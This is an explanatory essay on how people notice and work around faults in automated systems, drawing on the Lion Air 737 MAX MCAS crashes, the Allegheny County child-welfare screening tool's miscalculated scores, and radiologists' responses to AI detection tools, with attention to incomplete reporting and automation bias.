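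The original sensor on the left side of this aircraft had an intermittent fault. From October 26, warning flags sometimes replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. Engineers ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased the fault messages, and each time the problem seemed to go away. The sensor failed only when it was cold, so it worked on a short, low flight to Lombok and back. By October 27 the flight recorder had captured the flags on three flights, but the maintenance log listed only two.

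On October 28 an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it. Later tests showed that the standard installation check would have revealed the error. The engineer had not recorded the results of the check, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as Flight 043 with 182 passengers. As it took off, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, or lose lift, and it kept shaking for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his were wrong and handed control to the first officer. The first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold back. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned them that the aircraft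 was diving.

The captain saw the stabilizer moving without a command from either pilot. He treated this as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault whose first response steps pilots memorize, and flipped two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. The nose-down movement stopped. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, and the movement returned almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

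This was good troubleshooting, and by turning the motor back on he confirmed that the switches had stopped the movement. But Boeing's safety assessment, following FAA guidance, assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted movement within three seconds. This crew took about three minutes and 40 seconds to use the switches, and by then MCAS had activated 12 times.

The captain then flew on to Jakarta, because none of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights since 2001 on which the stall warning had gone off, and only five, including this one, had continued to their destination. KNKT called the decision highly unusual. The captain seems to have known that the flight was not normal, since he kept the seat belt sign on throughout and had the off-duty pilot help monitor the instruments and checklists.

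### What went into the log

After landing, the captain spoke to an engineer and made an entry in the maintenance log. He wrote that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed after takeoff and that the FEEL DIFF PRESS light, a warning about the system that controls how heavy the column feels, had come on. He left out the shaking column, the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches, and the hour or more of trimming by hand.

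He recorded only the three problems that had appeared as messages or lights. He left out the shaking because he thought it was only a consequence of the disagreeing speed readings. KNKT attributes the incomplete entry to an incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected. He was right that the symptoms had a common cause, but the engineer needed the full list to find it.

Once the aircraft had landed, the crew or someone after them also returned the cutout switches to their normal position. An engineer who found them switched off would have had reason to ask why.

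The captain also filed an electronic safety report. Unlike the log, it mentioned that the automatic trim had been "running to the wrong direction". He had never heard of MCAS, so he blamed the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. But he again left out the cutout switches and the shaking column, and he ended by saying that the aircraft had landed safely. He sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and thought it described a routine technical problem. The safety department did not process reports outside office hours. It acknowledged this one at about 8:30 the next morning, some two hours after the crash.

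In Jakarta, the engineer worked from the log. Following the troubleshooting guide for disagreeing altitudes, the engineer flushed the left-side air pressure sensors, then cleaned an electrical connector on the computer responsible for the warning light. The tests passed, and the engineer released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. without doing one required leak test, which would have made no difference to the real fault. Neither that guide nor the one for disagreeing speeds called for checking the angle sensor's readings.

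A different message, "AOA DISAGREE", would have led the engineer to the sensor. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this alert, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. The captain could not log the alert because his aircraft could not show it. Boeing discovered the mistake after the MAX entered service, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next software update.

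It would be unfair to blame the log alone, and a complete entry might not have led the engineer to the sensor that night. But Lion Air required pilots to report stall warnings, and the crew had so much difficulty controlling the aircraft that the flight met the legal definition of a serious incident, which KNKT would have had to investigate. A full account would have given somebody much stronger reason to ground the aircraft.

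### What the next crew knew

The crew of Flight 610 could have read in the log that the speeds and altitudes had disagreed and that an engineer had dealt with the problem, but the log contained nothing about the stabilizer or the switches. In their briefing, which the cockpit voice recorder picked up, they discussed an unserviceable navigation instrument, the taxi route and the weather, but not the previous flight's problems.

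The captain of Flight 043 had been better prepared. Before takeoff he had talked to the engineer in Denpasar about the earlier faults and the new sensor, and he mentioned the sensor in his own briefing. KNKT thinks this helped him identify the problem, so in this instance the conversation was more useful than the log.

On Flight 610 the control column began to shake at takeoff, as it had the night before. The first officer spent several minutes looking for and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, while the captain flew. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up with the trim switch. He did this about 20 times in a little over five minutes. He also had a flight attendant call an engineer, who was traveling as a passenger, to the cockpit.

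The captain then asked the first officer to take over, but did not mention that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts that did not cancel MCAS's nose-down trim. The force needed to hold the column rose to about 100 pounds, and the aircraft hit the water roughly a minute after the handover.

Twice in twelve hours, a pilot did not pass on a fix to another pilot, and the second time they were sitting next to each other. KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing. He may have been too busy, he may have assumed that any pilot would trim against a heavy column, or he may not have realised how much he was trimming. The last possibility is similar to the case of the Therac-25 operator, who had no reason to mention her typing speed.

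### An unexplained practice and an unrecorded fix

At Asiana, pilots told each other what to do with the switches but apparently not why, and a crew that did not know the reason left out the essential step. One written sentence could have prevented this by explaining that both flight directors must be off at the same time so that the autothrottle controls speed again. The Lion Air captain had tested a complete fix and could have described it in one line, but the log had a prompt only for what had gone wrong, which he thought he had reported.

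Boeing saw the first Lion Air flight differently. In a statement quoted by AviationNews.eu after the preliminary report, Boeing stressed that the crew had used the runaway stabilizer checklist, which was already in the manual and was the right procedure whatever caused the stabilizer to move. On this view, the crew had no secret to pass on, and using the cutout switches was not strictly a workaround because it was an official procedure. But Arab News noted that Boeing's statement did not mention the new anti-stall system that was missing from the manual.

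Boeing was right that the procedure existed, but the captain had discovered that it applied to this fault, which was far from obvious. A runaway stabilizer typically moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and then started again. The crew also had to deal with a shaking control column and several misleading warnings. The crew of Flight 610 had the same checklist on board but never reached it.

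After the crash, the fix did reach other pilots. On November 6, 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin emphasizing the runaway stabilizer procedure for when a bad sensor reading pushed the nose down. Lion Air told its pilots to describe faults in detail, brief the engineer fully and report speed or altitude disagreements as serious occurrences.

On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off the same system on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. KNKT, citing Ethiopia's preliminary findings, says the crew carried out the procedure and used the cutout switches, but then could not trim the aircraft by hand. They lost control and the aircraft crashed. The fix that had saved Flight 043 evidently depended on conditions that the written steps did not capture, perhaps including the aircraft's speed and how far the stabilizer had already moved.

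Boeing then changed MCAS itself. The new version compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can never push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

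## Child welfare screeners and miscalculated risk scores

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a statistical model trained on past cases, unlike the Therac-25 and the two Boeing systems, which followed rules their designers had written. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used it since August 2016. During the first 17 months, a technical fault gave the model wrong data about many families, so it often displayed the wrong score. Nobody had told the staff about the fault, but they still compensated for many of the errors.

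### How the tool scores a call

The county runs a hotline for teachers, relatives and others who suspect that someone is neglecting or abusing a child. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. The county can investigate or dismiss the rest. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in the county's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then makes the decision.

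The tool uses hundreds of data items about the people named in the report, including earlier referrals, criminal justice records and behavioral health records. In the first version, one model estimated the probability that the child would be placed outside the home, and another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score either model gave any child in the report. A placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but staff could still dismiss a flagged report if a supervisor approved.

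According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool now estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years because of serious safety problems. Screeners mostly want to know whether the child is safe now, so they can reasonably disagree with a score even when it correctly estimates the chance of removal.

### Zeros in place of a family's history

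The main fault was in the database queries that ran when a screener requested a score. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with six earlier referrals, for example, could be scored as if it had none.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners had seen with the scores the model should have given. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate, reports about families already under investigation, and reports without a score. This left 27,575 records from 11,802 referrals, because one referral can involve several children.

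Screeners did use the tool. They sent about 45% of referrals for investigation before and after it was introduced, but chose different ones. Among referrals that deserved the mandatory flag, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners treated referrals with the same displayed score differently depending on whether it was correct, so they were not following the scores blindly. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the screeners seem to have chosen well. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, screeners chose to investigate referrals that should have had a flag about as often as those that had one.

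Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all flagged referrals for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. At lower scores, they treated overestimated referrals much like correctly scored ones.

The same researchers published a longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and a slightly different sample (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). It reports that, of 10,946 referrals, the displayed score was exactly right for 22%, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. The errors were often small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had the mandatory flag did not get it.

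### Did the screeners notice anything?

Only 41 referrals in the later sample were flagged by mistake. Screeners seem to have investigated these more often than similar referrals without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the pattern may reflect automation bias where dismissing a case required a supervisor's approval.

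The fault was also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a case's features how wrong its score would be. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk in ways that screeners would have noticed even without a score. Neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault, so nobody could work out which cases from before the tool existed would have received distorted scores.

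Legitimate changes to the records also caused some of the mismatches, because the researchers used scores recalculated later, when the record might name a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information to the record, some scores could look too low partly because the screener had sent the case for investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered much less than the false zeros.

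The screeners listened to the caller, read the family's history and formed their own view, which the score only partly changed. They probably didn't notice that the scores were wrong. The correct records were still in the county's data system, and many screeners had learned to read them before the tool existed. This kind of independent judgment protects against faults that nobody has identified yet, which knowledge of workarounds cannot do, but screeners can't report errors they haven't noticed.

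De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but they also see a risk that screeners would have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. A cruder fault was much easier to see because it gave newborns a score of 0, which isn't on the scale. It affected the tool's first four months, and the county had corrected it by the end of November 2016.

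Evidence of this kind is rare because researchers can't ethically show false scores to people who are deciding whether to investigate a real family. Laboratory experiments can control the errors, but people may behave differently when no child is at risk. In this case, the county found the fault itself, had a record of what screeners saw, and let outsiders publish the results. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such faults are common but rarely disclosed.

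### What screeners knew about families and believed about the model

De-Arteaga and colleagues could only infer from the data how screeners had compensated. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the agency and spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

The staff often knew things the model had no data about. In one case the score seemed high mainly because of the father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative. Staff also recognized "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody dispute repeatedly report each other, which raises the score.

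Screeners knew much less about the model itself. The county had published detailed documentation online, but it told staff little about the model so that they could not manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Screeners found their own ways to learn about it. They bet on what a score would be before they ran the tool, and they discussed surprising scores with colleagues in their open-plan office. Some ran the tool with and without a particular family member and compared the results.

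Kawakami and colleagues checked the resulting beliefs against the published description of the model:

| What staff believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but a larger number of children lowers it |
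| A history of using public services raises the score | Partly correct: substance abuse records raise it slightly, some mental health records lower it slightly, and welfare records have not counted since November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Wrong since 2018 |

Most of these beliefs were at least partly right, even though the screeners were working from single scores. But the mistaken ones could lead to bad overrides. A screener who thinks a family's many children have inflated its risk score, when they have actually lowered it, will discount the score.

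Staff sometimes discovered such mistakes by accident. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to a case and watched the score rise. Other surprises remained unexplained, such as when a supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

One participant knew that allegations counted toward the risk score and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, so as not to raise the score unfairly. This was a true workaround, much like that of the engineers who entered false temperature coefficients for hot pipes. It may also have left a less complete record for the next person to open the file.

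### Feedback that staff gave up on

The county had a way to collect this knowledge. Staff who overrode a mandatory flag had to explain why in a text box, which its designers also meant as a place for feedback on the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff often heard nothing back, or got a reply explaining why the score was right. Some had given up on leaving feedback, and one said "there's no point".

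Staff also believed the county's analytics team was watching how often they overrode the flags. Some admitted they had followed a high score against their own judgment so they wouldn't be accused of not using the tool. A count of overrides would have missed these disagreements. Staff's own accounts can be unreliable too. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but a researcher then watched them switch from dismissing a report to investigating it because the score was high.

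The county did act on one complaint in 2018, when it added the type of allegation to the model because staff had wanted the model to consider it. Some staff still thought the allegation type made little difference when Kawakami and colleagues visited, which suggests that the county had not explained the change well.

More recently, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found similar habits in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they rarely changed their decision to match it, and they said that the algorithm put too much weight on history and lacked context. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a caseworker can make them about almost any score, including a correct one.

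### Discretion and racial disparities

Letting staff correct scores also lets them act on their own prejudices. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Screeners in Allegheny County seem to have reduced the racial disparity that the tool alone would have produced. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) first reported this, and the team repeated the analysis after the county sent them better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the tool alone would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points.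 Screeners using the tool sent 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

The comparison is slightly uneven because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children overall. When Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant, they still found a gap between referrals involving Black children and all others of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for the screeners.

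Screeners may have narrowed the gap without intending to. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a screener who ignored a parent's ten-year-old prison record because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

But the gap had also been 9 points before screeners had the tool, so they were no fairer with it than without it. At the same level of assessed risk, screeners were also more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. This could reflect bias, or details of the calls that the score left out.

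Scores can also help staff correct their own mistakes. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, found that access to the scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

It isn't clear whether the screeners or the tool made more accurate decisions. The team's first analysis put the tool ahead by 4.5 percentage points, but the second put the screeners ahead by 2, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the earlier conclusion. They add that judging by the tool's targets tests the screeners on a task they were not trying to do.

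### The tool in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions reports of legal scrutiny over the tool's use of disability information, and critics' concern that records of public services partly measure poverty.

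The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI. One entry, *Incident 502*, cites an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found higher scores for households with disabled residents. A supervisor had made much the same complaint to Kawakami and colleagues, saying that using public services raises a family's score even though it doesn't mean anyone is mistreating the child. The concerns in the database entry, however, came from outsiders who analysed data.

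The county's staff may not compensate so well again. Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners in such a hotline follow the scores more closely than senior colleagues who made these decisions before the hotline had the tool. That may do no harm while the scores are correct, but newer screeners would probably catch fewer errors if the zeros came back.

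## Radiologists and the false alarms of image-reading AI

Radiologists who use a detection tool usually see a mark on one spot of an image and can examine that spot, whereas child welfare screeners saw only a number and had to guess what had produced it. This makes many false alarms easy to recognise, and radiologists have been dismissing them since the late 1990s. But they also dismiss correct marks, and they have no mark to examine when the tool misses something.

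### What fools a detection tool

A detection tool picks out spots on a medical image that might be abnormal, estimates how likely each is to be a real finding, and discards those below a cut-off. It marks the rest, often with a circle or a box. If its designers set the cut-off low, the tool will miss fewer real findings but mark more harmless spots that look like disease.

Lung nodules are a good example. These small lumps, occasionally cancerous, appear on a CT scan as white spots, and so do blood vessels seen in cross-section. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices, so a radiologist can tell the two apart by scrolling through them. A vessel continues into the neighbouring slices, while a nodule ends abruptly.

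Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe other look-alikes that AI tools flagged at a large American teaching hospital. A lung tool marked bits of bone that protruded into the chest. A breast tool marked scars, and calcium deposits that had not changed in years. At the Brisbane hospital where Naicker and colleagues interviewed staff, a consultant complained that the tool had circled feces in a bend of the colon.

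Radiologists can learn to recognise all of these, but they get better feedback on some than on others. They can see within seconds that a mark is on bone, but it may take a biopsy or years of follow-up to find out whether they were right to dismiss a mark on a calcium deposit in the breast.

### Hundreds of marks for each cancer

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. By 2016 more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography used such software, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*.

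The early programs put up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, and screening found about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms. At those rates, a radiologist would see as many as 950 marks for every cancer. A published estimate was higher, at nearly 2,000 false marks for each mark on a cancer.

*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. This was reasonable because nearly all the marks were wrong. But a radiologist who rejected every mark without looking would also have been right more than 99% of the time, and would have gained nothing from the software.

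Radiologists also dismissed correct marks. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD* reports a University of Chicago study in which radiologists dismissed 70% of the correct marks. The problem was smaller in a British trial described in AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored*. Readers recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer for more tests and ignored the software's correct marks for 16 others. The researchers looked at tumor size, the number of marks and other features, but found no obvious pattern in which marks the readers had ignored. Without a pattern, it would be hard to warn radiologists about which correct marks they tend to dismiss.

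Studies disagreed about whether the software helped. The study with the 97.4% rejection rate also found that radiologists detected 19.5% more cancers with the software. But a larger study compared 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. It found that cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, while biopsies rose by about 20%. Only 156 women at the seven facilities developed cancer after the software was introduced, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

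Radiologists rejected nearly every mark but still sent more women for biopsies. At the seven facilities, the share of women recalled for more tests rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, or 31 more women per 1,000. If each mammogram had three marks, radiologists could have produced this whole increase by accepting about one mark in 100. When a tool raises so many false alarms, even users who reject almost all of them can accept enough to cause harm.

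### The chest CT tool in Brisbane

The Brisbane hospital's tool used several neural networks to examine more than one organ. Four radiologists tried it in 2021 and liked it. Naicker and colleagues then held 43 interviews about the tool with consultants, registrars (doctors training as radiologists) and radiographers (who operate the scanners). They counted the things people said made the tool harder to use (barriers) or easier to use (enablers).

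| Phase | Interviews | Barriers | Enablers | Most common kind of barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the tool | 16 | 56 | 18 | Organisation (26) |
| Eight-week rollout | 9 | 55 | 14 | Technology (31) |
| Year after | 18 | 82 | 33 | Technology (41) |

Barriers per interview rose from 3.5 before the tool to 6.1 during the rollout, then fell to 4.6 in the final year. Enablers per interview rose throughout, from 1.1 to 1.8. The totals suggest that things got worse in the final year, but the researchers did twice as many interviews then as during the rollout. The per-interview count is rough, since a trivial complaint counts as much as a serious one, but it fits the interviews, in which some people had found a use for the tool by the end and others had given up on it.

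Before the tool arrived, staff worried mostly about poor planning and training. During the rollout they complained about inaccurate marks and too many extra images. One registrar called the tool's method a "splatter approach". Another saw pictures with circles on them and didn't know what they were for.

By the final year, radiologists had developed several habits:

- **Ignoring marks.** Some learned to skip the kinds of output that were seldom useful. One consultant usually ignored the tool altogether, because verifying "each little dot" took too long.
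- **Going back to the plain scan.** One consultant used the marks only to find things, then returned to the unmarked images to work out what they were, because the tool hid some of the detail.
- **Delaying sign-off.** The AI results could arrive after the radiologist had read the scan. One consultant held reports back for a few hours so as not to sign them before the results came in.
- **Checking at the end.** Several read the scan first and then compared their findings with the tool's. One had usually written the report by then and seldom changed it.

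It is hard to say which of these were workarounds, because the hospital had barely established an official procedure. One registrar recalled a single meeting announcing the tool, and a radiographer said that nobody had told most of the radiographers about it. The delayed reports are the clearest case of users compensating for a defect, but they worked against the hospital's hope that the tool would speed up reporting.

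Legal worries made it harder to ignore false alarms. One consultant said radiologists feel obliged to comment on anything that appears on the screen. Another said a report on every possible dot in the chest would be ten pages long and nobody would read it. A registrar asked whether the vendor or the radiologist would be liable if the software made a mistake, and said the department still hadn't settled this.

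The consultant who knew of no way to send feedback, and who was interviewed before the tool went live, also remarked that people in public hospitals "tend to put up with inefficiencies". This is how first-order problem solving looks to someone doing it. The remark shows low expectations, but it doesn't show that the hospital never created a channel for feedback. The paper is inconsistent about what happened later. Its summary table lists structured monitoring and formal training as emerging in the final year, but the text describes a continuing lack of structured improvement, and staff interviewed that year were still asking for training.

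Staff turnover also made it hard for the department to learn. Radiologists rotated between hospitals and shifts, so many used the tool only occasionally, and only nine people gave interviews in more than one phase. A registrar who had worked out which marks to skip might soon leave, and the replacement would have to work it out again. Naicker and colleagues recommend short training modules for newcomers, a shared library of materials and local staff who champion the tool.

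The interviews are people's own accounts of what they did. The researchers did not check the marks against the patients' eventual diagnoses, so nobody can tell how many of the ignored marks were right.

### Marks that come without reasons

Over ten months in 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues watched 40 radiologists in three departments of the American hospital for more than 500 hours and saw them make over 1,000 diagnoses. One department used AI to find lung nodules on CT scans, another to find signs of cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate the maturity of children's bones from an X-ray of the hand.

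In all three departments, the radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result. The two differed in most cases, and none of the tools explained its output. The departments dealt with this differently.

The lung radiologists investigated a spot the AI had marked by zooming in, scrolling through the slices around it, changing the contrast and comparing it with older scans. One of them reviewed three marks on spots he hadn't flagged himself, rejecting one and accepting two. When the AI failed to load one afternoon, a colleague messaged and then phoned a technician to get the results, and was reluctant to finish the report without them.

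The breast radiologists glanced at most of the AI's marks and dismissed them. They each read more than 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes per case, and years of false alarms had convinced them that the marks weren't worth their time. The bone radiologists tried to work out why the AI disagreed with them, but they had only one X-ray and a textbook of standard images to consult, and they seldom learned anything new by looking at both again.

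Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to investigate if the tool can settle a real doubt and they have time and other images to check it against. If this is right, the lung radiologists were not simply more diligent, since a CT scan lets a radiologist test a mark in several ways that a single X-ray of a hand does not.

*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, draws the contrast less sharply. It is based on about half as many diagnoses and reports that both lung and breast radiologists rarely changed their conclusions after seeing the marks. The departments may therefore differ only in degree.

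In the earlier paper, senior radiologists tended to be more dismissive of the tools than trainees were. One admitted to not always opening the marks when in a rush, adding that this was "probably not appropriate". Trainees consulted the tools more earnestly. One said he was bad at finding nodules by scrolling and relied on the marks to make them stand out. When a senior lung radiologist dismisses a mark, she may be drawing on experience with thousands of earlier ones, which the trainee beside her can't see.

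The standard textbook for estimating bone age goes up in steps of about a year, so radiologists in the bone department traditionally reported whole years or a range between two. The AI gave years and months, and at least one radiologist had begun to imitate it. Some of her colleagues thought such precision made no sense.

The hospital's vendors updated the lung and breast tools repeatedly, but Lebovitz found that users formed their opinions early and kept them. Workarounds rely on knowledge of a tool's errors, which can go out of date whenever the maker changes the tool. A radiologist who has stopped examining the marks is unlikely to notice an improvement.

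The researchers also did not know who was right when the breast radiologists overruled the AI. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot that the AI had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images and judged the spot harmless, so the AI may have been right. The hospital had no long-term record of patients' health to check such cases against.

### Fewer rejections over time

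*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers a larger sample of 117,063 CT scans of the lung arteries, which 389 radiologists in one American health system read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The system introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area.

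In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the drop could reflect learning, if radiologists saw that the alerts were usually right, or automation bias, if they stopped questioning them. Suppose that 12 of every 100 alerts are false. A radiologist who rejects exactly those 12 and one who rejects 12 at random have the same rejection rate, but the second wrongly dismisses about 11 real clots and accepts about 11 false ones. Telling them apart requires knowing which alerts were correct. The maker also improved the tool's integration with the reading software during these years, which may have changed how radiologists responded to it.

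Individual habits still differed widely after five years. Some radiologists rejected half of the alerts and others almost none, and how often they agreed with the AI was not clearly related to their years of experience. The software recorded how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the alerts. Those who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with the AI most often, 91% of the time. Those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed 81% of the time. The 8% group may have been bypassing the tool, and the 45% group examining it closely. If so, counting overrides would not distinguish the least attentive users from the most careful.

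Repeat scans give only limited help in judging whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan in 54% of cases. The first diagnosis might have been wrong, or treatment might have cleared the clot. Also, fewer than 4% of patients had a second scan in that time.

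Mortality did not noticeably change after the tool was introduced, even though the number of scans rose by 16%. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but many things affect whether such patients survive, and a small number of missed clots could easily go unnoticed in the overall death rate.

### When the AI misleads the expert

Hospitals often justify these tools by saying that a radiologist makes the final decision and will catch the errors. In an experiment between 2020 and 2022, researchers tested this claim with fake AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

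In the first session, the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, they saw what they believed were results from different AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results themselves and made 12 of the 90 wrong. Four of the wrong results labeled a cancer as normal, and eight labeled a healthy chest as abnormal. The researchers varied whether they said the AI's results would stay in the patient's file and whether a box appeared around the suspicious area.

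| Session | Cancers missed, where the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless follow-ups, where the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed hardly any of these four cancers when they worked alone, but up to a third of them when the AI classified the images as normal. They did better with the AI than without it when its results were correct, so the experiment is not an argument against using such tools. But it does show that a radiologist who can find a cancer unaided may miss it after seeing an AI result that classifies the image as normal.

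Both changes to the display seemed to help. Adding a box reduced missed cancers, and telling radiologists that the results would be deleted reduced needless follow-ups. The other differences between the three AI sessions could have been due to chance. The box helped with missed cancers even though those images had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the other images, which left them more attention for these.

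The experiment was small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 readings, with five people each reading four images. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers picked images that radiologists would probably get right on their own, which left plenty of room for the AI to mislead them.

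Earlier mammography research had suggested the same thing. Alberdi and colleagues compared readers with and without detection software. On cancers that the software had failed to mark, 46% of readings without it were correct, compared with 21% of readings with it. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* quotes Alberdi as saying that "the computer was biasing people's decisions". When the software placed no mark, readers were less likely to recall a patient, whether or not she had cancer.

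Skill at reading images may not protect readers from trusting software when it misses a cancer. The review *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis of data from 50 people who read 180 mammograms with and without software. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. Six readers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result makes sense because the best readers would have found many of those cancers on their own, so they had the most to lose by trusting software that missed them.

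The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County did better, since they often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. But they could check the score against a caller's account and the family's records. The radiologists in the experiment had a single frontal X-ray and no patient history. In a hospital they would normally know more about the patient, and might resist a wrong result more often.

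### Who records the disagreements

A hospital could learn more about its AI's false alarms and misses by recording when its radiologists disagree with it. Becker, Kotter and colleagues (2022), in *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, asked members of the European Society of Radiology whether such disagreements were recorded. Of 185 who used AI for diagnosis, 82 said yes, 89 said no, and 14 skipped the question.

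Even this probably overstates how common such records were. Only 2.5% of the 27,700 radiologists invited to the survey responded, and those who did were probably unusually interested in AI. About half of the AI users worked at academic institutions, and Becker and colleagues note that some of the records there may have come from research projects rather than routine care.

To find out who was right in a recorded disagreement, the hospital has to compare both opinions with the patient's final diagnosis. Only 56 of the 185 said that their hospital did this regularly. The comparison can also catch errors that the radiologist and the AI agreed on, such as when the AI misses a cancer and the radiologist goes along with it. A log of disagreements would not include these errors, and the experiment with fake results suggests that they could be fairly common.

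Some of the evidence is lost earlier, when radiologists write their reports. Only 64 of the 185 respondents said their reports mentioned the use of AI, so a doctor who goes back to the original report on a missed cancer often won't learn that an AI had called the scan normal.

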